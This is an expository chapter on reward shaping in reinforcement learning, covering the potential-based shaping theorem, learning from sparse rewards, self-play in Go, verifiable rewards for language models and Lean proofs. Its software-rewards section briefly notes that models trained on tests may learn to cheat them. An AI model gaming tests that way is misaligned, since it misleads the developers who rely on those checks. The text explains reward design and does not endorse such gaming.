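The theorem states that the optimal policies under $R + F$ are exactly the optimal policies under $R$.

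To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. (With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term goes to zero.) The total depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state $s$, and every action value $Q(s,a)$, by $\Phi(s)$. If moving left was better than moving right by 0.3 before shaping, it is still better by 0.3 afterwards. Similarly, a policy that was 0.1 short of optimal is still 0.1 short.

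Parr (2024) notes in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, that people sometimes leave out the $\gamma$ in the formula. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 3, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without the $\gamma$, stepping up earns 3 and stepping back loses 3 one step later, which is discounted to 2.7. The agent gains 0.3 on each round trip, which could again be enough to keep it from finishing. With the $\gamma$, stepping up earns 2.7, so the round trip gains nothing.

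Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other added reward makes a bad policy optimal for some combination of environment and base reward.

Other bonuses can also be harmless. The bonus of 0.18 in Murphy's corridor is not potential-based, because the agent can collect it repeatedly without giving anything back, yet it left the optimal policy unchanged. But we know this only because we calculated the values in that corridor. A designer who uses a potential doesn't have to do this calculation, and the guarantee holds even if the designer knows neither the transition probabilities nor the optimal policy.

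### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation can fail if the episode ends. After $N$ steps, a path that ends in state $s_N$ has a shaping total of

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term depends on where and when the agent finishes, so it can change which policy is best. In an example from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent's present state has a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first choice earns 900 after shaping and the second earns 109, so the agent picks the state with no reward. It makes the same choice for any $\gamma$ above 10/99.

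Grześ shows that setting the potential of every final state to 0 solves the problem. The two choices then earn 0 and 100, as they should. Canceling the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end could also have misleading potentials, and the agent would keep whatever it had gained from them.

The rule also applies when training stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. The state the agent is in at that moment counts as final and needs a potential of 0, although it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. If the designer overlooks this, the task can change even though the base reward stays the same.

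### The ideal potential is the solution

The theorem permits any potential, including a useless one. If the designer wants the agent to learn as quickly as possible, Ng and colleagues suggest a particular choice, the optimal value function $V^*$. The expected shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This expected reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for every other action. An agent that knows these expected rewards can behave optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate one, without considering what happens later.

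In Murphy's corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the calculation is:

| Cell | Potential ($V^*$) | Shaped reward for down | Shaped reward for up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Under the original reward, an agent in cell 1 gets 0 whether it moves up or down, and has to discover that moving down leads to the goal two steps later. After shaping, the agent can tell the two actions apart by trying each once.

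The losses for moving up are the same penalties as in the formula for all the rewards that fit a known policy. Shaping with $V^*$ turns a reward for reaching the goal into one that penalises every departure from the optimal policy. The designer must already have solved the problem to write this shaped reward, because it requires knowing $V^*$.

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar ideal. He defines the "reward horizon" as the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately, and argues that the purpose of shaping is to shorten it. A designer can reduce the horizon to one step, the shortest possible, with a shaping reward equal to the "opportunity value", which is the value of the state after the action minus the value of the state before it.

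Other potentials can work as well as $V^*$. If the cells have potentials of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, moving down has the higher shaped reward in every cell, so choosing the highest immediate reward still leads to the goal. But with potentials of 1, 2 and 3, moving down from cell 3 earns 1 − 3 = −2, and moving up earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would turn back just before the goal. By the theorem, moving down is still optimal, but the agent has to look further ahead to find that policy.

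Any potential that lets the agent stop looking ahead must contain a solution, in the sense that someone who knew the potential, the base reward and the transition probabilities could calculate the best immediate choice in each state, and those choices would form an optimal policy. The sceptic is therefore right that perfect guidance requires a solution. Useful guidance may require much less, and most of the later theory concerns how much it requires.

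Ng and colleagues' experiments used rough estimates of $V^*$. On a square grid where each step gave a reward of −1, an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal would move about 0.8 cells closer per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell 10 cells from the goal therefore had a potential of −12.5. They also tried a potential half as large.

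In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is a guess at how many steps the task takes. If $t$ is 50, the potential rises from −45 with no flags to −5 with all four. The designer has to know that the flags are steps towards the goal and have some idea of how long the task takes, but the formula contains no route between the flags.

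### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) explains what a potential does inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate of $Q^*(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, it moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards a new figure based on what just happened. The designer must choose the initial estimates.

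Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with estimates $Q$ and receives shaping rewards from a potential $\Phi$. The other receives no shaping, but starts with estimates $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Suppose both take action $a$ in state $s$, receive a base reward $r$ and arrive in state $s'$. The correction for the second learner is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

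Taking the potentials out of the brackets gives

$$r + \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the correction for the learner with shaping. The first corrections are therefore identical, so the estimates still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$ afterwards, and the same argument applies to the next step and all later ones. Within a state, the difference is the same for every action. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so the two learners also behave identically.

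A fixed potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state. In the corridor, using $V^*$ as the potential for a learner whose estimates start at 0 is the same as starting both estimates in cell 2 at 0.9. The estimate for moving down is then already correct. Moving up is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its estimate starts to fall the first time the agent tries it. The designer of a small problem could write the guess directly into the table of estimates and leave the reward unchanged.

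This also explains how shaping can make learning slower, even impractically slow, without changing the optimal policy. Wiewiora points out that if the estimates start too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they start too high and moves have predictable outcomes, the time is polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries another.

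Even the ideal potential can fail to help if the learner's initial estimates are poorly chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with $V^*$ as the potential. The learner soon learned to reach the goal when its initial estimates were 0, but when they were −1 or 1, it had not learned a good policy after 100,000 steps.

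With estimates of −1, the agent kept repeating a wrong move it had tried early on, because even a wrong move had a shaped reward well above −1 and so looked better than any untried action. With estimates of 1, every untried action looked better than the right one, so the agent had to try everything, often several times. Perfect knowledge of the solution didn't help until the numbers were on a suitable scale.

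To remedy this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-final state by a constant, chosen to match the initial estimates and the reward for an ordinary step. This worked well when the only reward was for reaching the goal. When every step gave a reward of −1, the agent learned quickly in some runs and got stuck in others. The shift had made ending an episode anywhere attractive, and the agent kept returning to a place where it had previously run out of time.

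They also derive limits on the size of the potential. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, other steps earn none, and the estimates start at 0, every non-final state needs a potential between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 makes the shaped reward for stepping into the goal negative, which discourages the agent from repeating that step. The corridor potentials of 1, 2 and 3 don't meet this requirement.

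### How much a rough guess can save

These results compare the perfect guess with guesses that may be useless. To say what a rough guess is worth, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measure how far it is from the truth. The designer supplies an estimate $\tilde V(s)$ for each state, and a factor $\beta \ge 1$ such that

$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

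If $\beta$ is 2, for example, the true value is between the estimate and twice the estimate. The proof relies on the upper limit, and the designer does not need to know the best action in any state.

Their method modifies UCBVI, an existing optimistic algorithm that counts the outcomes of each action and plans as if rarely tried actions earned an extra reward, called an exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, so the agent tests every action for a while and then abandons the ones that turn out poor. But without other information, it may have to visit every state to check for valuable rewards.

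The algorithm uses the estimate $\tilde V$ in two ways. First, $\tilde V$ scales the exploration bonus. Rewards in this setting are at most 1 per step, so in an episode of 100 steps the ordinary algorithm must allow for values up to 100. If the designer knows that no state is worth more than 2, the bonus can be much smaller and the agent can stop testing poor actions sooner. Second, the algorithm clips its optimistic value for each state $s$ at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

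Clipping lets the agent ignore whole regions. Suppose an agent at a junction can earn 10 by going left, and the designer's estimate for the first room on the right is 4. If $\beta$ is 2, that room is worth at most 8, so going right must be a mistake as long as the step itself earns nothing. After a few visits, the agent has learned where the right-hand door leads and never again needs to enter any state reachable only through it. If $\beta$ is 3, the limit is 12, and the agent has to explore the rooms on the right to find out whether they are worth more than 10.

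Gupta and colleagues express the benefit in terms of regret, the total reward the agent loses over $T$ episodes by not following the optimal policy from the start. Let $S_{\text{remain}}$ be the states that the estimate cannot rule out, $A$ the actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\tilde V_{\max}$ the largest estimate. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their upper bound on regret is

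$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

A second term accounts for the regret from discovering which regions to ignore, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The corresponding bound for ordinary UCBVI has $H^2$ in place of $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ and depends on the total number of states.

The reduction depends on how much the designer knows. If the estimate rules out half of the states, the square root falls by about 29%. It falls by 90% only if the estimate rules out 99% of them. If the estimate rules out none, the only possible benefit over ordinary search comes from smaller bonuses.

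How much shaping helps depends on the shape of the environment as well as the accuracy of the estimate. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, shaping helped a great deal when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, so that half of the states were irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where the agent had only one way to go and could not skip any states. Changing $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning.

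The designer may not know how accurate the estimate is. When the algorithm chose between several values of $\beta$ during training, it did about as well as when it was given the right one, at least when the estimate's errors were moderate.

Gupta and colleagues, however, made their estimates by multiplying the true $V^*$ by a random factor in each state. The simulations therefore show what an agent can do with an estimate of a given quality, but not whether a designer could produce one for an unsolved problem. The theorem also covers only an algorithm that uses the estimate for bonuses and clipping, not the more common practice of adding a few terms to the reward and running a standard learning algorithm.

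That practice often departs from the potential form too. Parr tells his students that everybody changed how they did shaping after Ng and colleagues' paper, but Gupta and colleagues report that potential-based shaping is rarely used in applications. They write that most designers craft rewards by hand from what they know of the task, which risks changing the optimal policy.

### Letting the learner supply the potential

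A possible reply to the sceptic is that the designer doesn't have to supply the potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, call using $V^*$ as the potential circular, since it requires the solution it is meant to help find. They replace it with the agent's current estimate of $V^*$, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. The potential changes whenever the estimate does, and the designer chooses only $\eta$.

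The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential, so this needs a separate proof. Adamczyk and colleagues show that the learning process settles down if

$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The potential then converges to $\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}V^*$, a scaled-down version of the ideal potential $V^*$, without anyone having supplied it. The optimal policy is the same as before.

They tested the method on 40 Atari video games with DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network stores the estimates. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in five of them. It got worse in six games. The median score across the games, relative to a human player, rose from about 45% to about 60%.

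Adamczyk and colleagues ran each game five times with each of six values of $\eta$, and these figures are for the value that did best in each game. Some of the improvement could therefore come from picking the luckiest of six settings. At the discount factor they used, 0.99, the convergence proof covers only values of $\eta$ below about 0.005. The best value overall was about 2, roughly 400 times larger, so the proof doesn't explain the result.

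It is also unclear how much guidance the method adds. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, with the simplest learning rule, which updates the value of a state after every step, the method is equivalent to ordinary learning with the rewards divided by $1+\eta$ and each correction multiplied by $1+\eta$. In that case, the agent learns exactly as it would with a different learning rate. With the more complicated rule used for the Atari games, the shaping also affects how far apart the estimates for different actions can be.

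The difficulty is greatest at the beginning, when the agent most needs help. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the only reward is at the goal. Until the agent reaches the goal, its estimates stay at 0, so the potential is 0 everywhere and there is no shaping. An agent that makes its own potential can only use its experience in a different way, while a designer who knows that the goal is to the north can provide information the agent hasn't yet gathered.

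Still, the method shows that a shaped reward does not have to encode the designer's knowledge of the solution. The designer rewards success, the agent finds some of that reward, and the shaping is derived from the agent's own results. This answers the sceptic's objection about guidance only for tasks in which the agent can find some reward unaided.

### Shaping cannot correct the base reward

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, so it cannot correct a base reward that favours the wrong policy.

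In the extreme case where the base reward is 0 everywhere, all policies have the same value. Shaping lowers the value of every policy at state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so they remain tied. A designer therefore cannot use a potential to specify where the agent should go. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about tasks with a goal, where the incentive to reach the goal has to come from the original reward.

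Better guidance can make matters worse when the reward is faulty. In the corridor with the bonus of 0.20 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, the optimal policy is to move back and forth between those cells forever. The optimal values under this reward are about 1.053 in cell 1, 0.947 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. If the designer uses them as the potential, an agent in cell 2 gets a shaped reward of 0 for stepping back to cell 1 and a penalty of 0.047 for moving towards the goal. Without this guidance, the agent might have explored too little to find the loop, but now it only has to compare those two rewards.

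## Experiments with rewards that state only the result

Shaping cannot correct a faulty base reward, so a designer may prefer one given only for the result, which leaves little to get wrong. The designer then needs only a way to check for success, but the learner has to find out how to succeed without help.

The earlier task of making twenty correct choices in a row is like a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until it opens. With $n$ choices between left and right, random guessing takes $2^n$ attempts on average, which is 1,024 for 10 choices and about a million for 20. At one attempt per second, 10 choices would take about 17 minutes, 20 would take 12 days, and 40 would take nearly 35,000 years.

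Several kinds of help reduce this cost, and none of them requires a designer who knows the combination.

| Help for a learner facing 20 choices | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| A click after every five correct choices | 4 × 32 = 128 |
| Prior habits that make each choice right 70% of the time | 1 / 0.7²⁰ ≈ 1,253 |
| Practice on a 10-choice lock with the same first half | 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 |

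The click signals partial progress, as a shaped reward does. The prior habits must come from earlier experience, and the shorter lock is an example of graded difficulty. The experiments below differ mainly in which of these the learner had.

### When paying for closeness misleads the search

A signal of progress helps only if it guides the search toward the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested this with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of small neural networks, let each one steer a robot for a fixed time, and then made altered copies of the networks with the highest scores. A network solved the maze if its robot finished within five units of the goal.

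In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, with the highest possible score for reaching it. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, and a robot in a dead end scored better than one that was halfway along the real route. In the harder maze, the real route first led away from the goal.

The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal except to decide when to stop. It scored a robot by how far its final position $x$ was from those of its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

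$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here "dist" is the squared distance between two final positions. The first robot to reach a dead end gets a high score, but the score for ending there falls as more robots do so, and the search shifts to other places. As a control, Lehman and Stanley gave robots random scores.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Random scores | Novelty |
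|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Harder maze | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for rewarding closeness to the goal. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness was no better than chance.

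The random scores also indicate how a purely sparse reward would have performed. A reward given only at the goal assigns every failed robot the same score, so until one succeeds, the algorithm has no basis for choosing which networks to copy. Leaving out the misleading signal was therefore not enough without also encouraging the search to try new things.

Novelty search did not require its designers to know the route through the maze, but they still had to choose a suitable measure of difference and a bounded environment. Lehman and Stanley decided that a robot's final position was the part of its behaviour that mattered. When they measured novelty by distance from the goal instead, robots in quite different places could count as the same, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Without the outer walls, a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything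 about mazes.

### Sparse and dense rewards on robots

Robotics offers a more direct comparison, because a designer can usually measure the distance to a goal and is tempted to pay for it. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its fingertip to a target:

- a guiding reward, which costs the agent its distance from the target at every step outside it and pays 1 for every step inside;
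- a contact reward, which pays 1 for every step inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- a minimum-time reward of −1 for every step, until the fingertip has reached the target and almost stopped, which ends the episode.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the minimum-time reward learned slowly and erratically, but after training they reached a large target about three times as fast as the others and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed on the target longer. Even when all the agents were scored by the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents did about as well as the guiding-reward agents on the large target and better on the small one.

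An agent gets the most from the guiding reward by reaching the target soon and staying there, so the weaker policies may reflect how the training went rather than a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. The minimum-time version also differed in more than its reward. Its episodes ended on success while the others ran for a fixed time, and only it required the arm to slow down. The experiment shows that a designer can do well without rewarding progress, but it doesn't isolate the reward as the cause of the better results.

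For an unsolved task, the more useful finding is that agents learned better from a sparse reward when they hit the target more often before training. Vasan and colleagues counted the hits an untrained agent made in 20,000 steps of random movement and, as a rule of thumb, looked for at least 10. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a success.

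The designer can change the number of hits without changing the reward. On a real robot arm, random movement produced about 13 hits when each attempt lasted 6 seconds before a reset, and about 8 when it lasted 30 seconds, because a robot that gets stuck wastes the rest of a long attempt. With suitable time limits, four kinds of physical robot learned to reach a target from camera images. Three of them needed little more than an hour of experience, and the fourth needed about four and a half hours. In another demonstration, the designers accepted a loose approach to the target at first and tightened the requirement as training went on.

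None of this would open the 20-choice lock, where 20,000 random attempts have about a 2% chance of producing at least one success. The robots could complete their tasks by chance. Their success tests were also less exact than "reach the target" suggests. For one arm, success meant a bean bag filled more than 12% of the camera image.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested how much extra guidance helps when the base reward is already dense. A simulated humanoid had to run and turn at commanded speeds, and the base reward rewarded it at every step for matching them. They compared this reward alone with two versions that added terms for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. One version added these terms directly, and the other used only changes in them, as potential-based shaping does.

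All three versions learned to run about equally well in ten training runs each, and the potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly. Their advantage was that badly chosen weights did less harm. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values, large direct terms made the robot hold the rewarded posture at the expense of running, while potential-based terms had much less effect on performance. At the usual weights, the directly rewarded robot ran at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' figure, while the robot with potential-based terms ran at 0.639 metres. The designers' guess was apparently not the best height for the robot, and the potential-based terms allowed it to run at a different one.

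With the base reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward. The potential-based terms corrected this, although in theory they shouldn't change which policy is best. Jeon and colleagues had left the discount out of the shaping formula to make training more stable. With a discount of 0.99, this is the same as adding 1% of each direct term to a proper potential:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

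Such a small addition probably did not change the task much. More likely, training on the base reward had settled on a stable but poor gait. Jeon and colleagues suggest that turning the legs inward helped the robot avoid falling early in training. They also noticed that the trained robots rolled their feet from heel to toe, although no term in the reward specified this.

### Guidance from self-play

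*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go from the results of its games alone. It saw no human games and began with random moves, which have no hope of beating a champion. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

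The program played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and became harder to beat as the program improved. A beginner who plays only champions loses whatever moves they make, so the results don't show which moves were better. Against an equal opponent, a player wins about half the time, and each result provides information about which moves work.

A win after 200 moves does not show which moves were good. To address this, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations before each move, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so at every position the network could learn to imitate the search, as well as to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

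Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored others that professionals had not used.

AlphaGo Zero is a very clear counterexample to the sceptic, though its conditions are unusual. The program had the exact rules of Go, so it could play millions of games against itself at no risk and look ahead without error. The rules also determine who wins each game. A designer who wants a robot to care for a patient has neither a perfect simulator nor a final score, and it is hard to see what could serve as the robot's equally matched opponent.

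### Language models trained on checkable answers

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A developer can then train it further by setting it problems and rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with a known number. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

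In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for using the required format, without giving it worked solutions. Training raised the score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from about 16% to over 70% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward did not directly depend on either habit.

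The reward also did not measure readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to follow, because a muddled derivation with the right answer received the same reward as a clear one. For the finished model, DeepSeek added written examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

The training method makes plain why the model's starting ability matters. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

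$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 4 of a model's 16 answers to a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

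A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is less than 1 in 60,000. Pretraining therefore serves the same purpose as the prior habits in the lock example, and using problems of varying difficulty ensures that some are neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

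In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues investigated whether the solutions found by models trained with reinforcement learning were already in the pretrained models. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when given many.

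This can happen because many attempts give a model more chances to solve problems it rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, and had somewhat narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

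Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, but the trained model succeeded. Whether such training finds new solutions may therefore depend on its length and the tasks it includes.

The dispute does not much affect the claim about designers, because even if Yue and colleagues are right, the person who wrote the reward did not have to identify the good reasoning. The knowledge came from the pretraining text, and training with the reward selected from it. But this does suggest a limit. If nothing in pretraining makes a solution even slightly likely, a model rewarded only for the right answer will almost never earn the reward, and so will have little to learn from.

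To mark the training problems, someone usually had to know the answers, though not the method for reaching them. An answer key alone cannot be used to mark a question that nobody has answered.

### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can check a proof without an answer key. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a mathematical argument. A mathematician writes a statement, and the program accepts any valid proof, including one that nobody has thought of. A statement can be much easier to write than to prove. Fermat stated his last theorem in one sentence, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

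In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leaving aside how the company trained the model, the manuscripts show how much easier it is to judge a result that comes with a formal check. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

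OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on such a mistake, but a human reader can easily miss one.

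Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries that more than half have not been formally checked, and he expects some of these to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The manuscripts cover 372 problems, about 9% of those in the evaluation.

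Without a formal check, experts can take a long time to determine whether a proof is correct. OpenAI met this difficulty in February, when it tried a model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. Correctness was "hard to establish without expert review", the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). After hearing from experts, it thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but it no longer believed one it had previously been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Having specialists reach and revise each verdict is too slow for a learning algorithm that needs thousands of judgements.

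Even a formal check covers only the statement written in Lean. Statements must be translated carefully because familiar notation can have an unfamiliar meaning. For Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, so a careless translation may turn a hard theorem into an easy or false one. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the paper it accompanied, so checking the code gave no evidence that the paper's argument was right. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

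Lean's check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that one of the thirty had a Lean proof. If a designer rewarded a program for every new theorem that Lean accepted, the program could collect rewards indefinitely by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on. A mathematician prevents this by supplying the statements to prove, but has to know which questions matter.

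### How far cheap checks extend

Go and formal proof are among the tasks whose results are easiest to check. Software tasks vary much more in how well they can be checked, because a computer can run a program but cannot measure everything that people want from it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for these tasks and found that the choice of reward depends largely on what a developer can check.

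When a model writes a short program from a description, tests take little compute and closely match the goal. The same is true when it translates code between languages, since the old and new programs should behave alike. For bug fixes in a large project, tests still give the best evidence of success, but running them for every attempt takes a lot of compute, so some developers train on substitutes that need less, such as similarity to an existing fix. When a model completes a fragment of code, there may be no whole program to run.

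Feedback is sparse here too, because a long program with one mistake can fail in the same way as complete nonsense. Some developers add a reward for similarity to a reference solution, but this requires a known solution and penalises correct programs written in an unusual way. Masud and colleagues recommend using similarity only to guide learning and using tests for the final judgement. Other developers reward intermediate steps that a compiler can verify, or reward good reasoning only when the finished program passes.

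In one code search project, a model wrote short descriptions of code so that people could find the code later. Most methods for writing such descriptions reward overlap with a human-written text. This project instead rewarded each description according to how high the right code ranked in the search results. The developers needed to know which code each search should find, but not what a good description looked like.

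A program that passes its tests may still be insecure, slow or impossible for another programmer to understand, and someone has to decide how much each of these matters. Some tests can also be cheated, and a reward that depends on them will encourage this. Of the tasks in the survey, security has some of the weakest checks. A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but no finite set of failed attacks proves that it has none. Developers who train models to find flaws therefore often reward agreement with people's existing labels for the code, so a model earns nothing for finding a real flaw that the labellers missed.

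## Studies of how people write reward functions

When an agent learns too slowly from a reward for the result alone, designers usually write a denser one and adjust it as they go. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the reward and trained again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares programs that automate this loop, reports that some researchers jokingly call it "graduate student descent". The name refers to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

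Trial and error is relevant to the sceptic's claim because a designer who keeps changing a reward until the agent behaves well may be building a solution into the reward without writing it down.

### A grid with food and water

Booth and colleagues studied the practice on a small problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. It can move, eat or drink at each of 200 steps. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

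The right behaviour is easy to describe: drink when thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat. A correct reward is even easier to describe, since it is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Someone could write this reward without knowing that the water matters.

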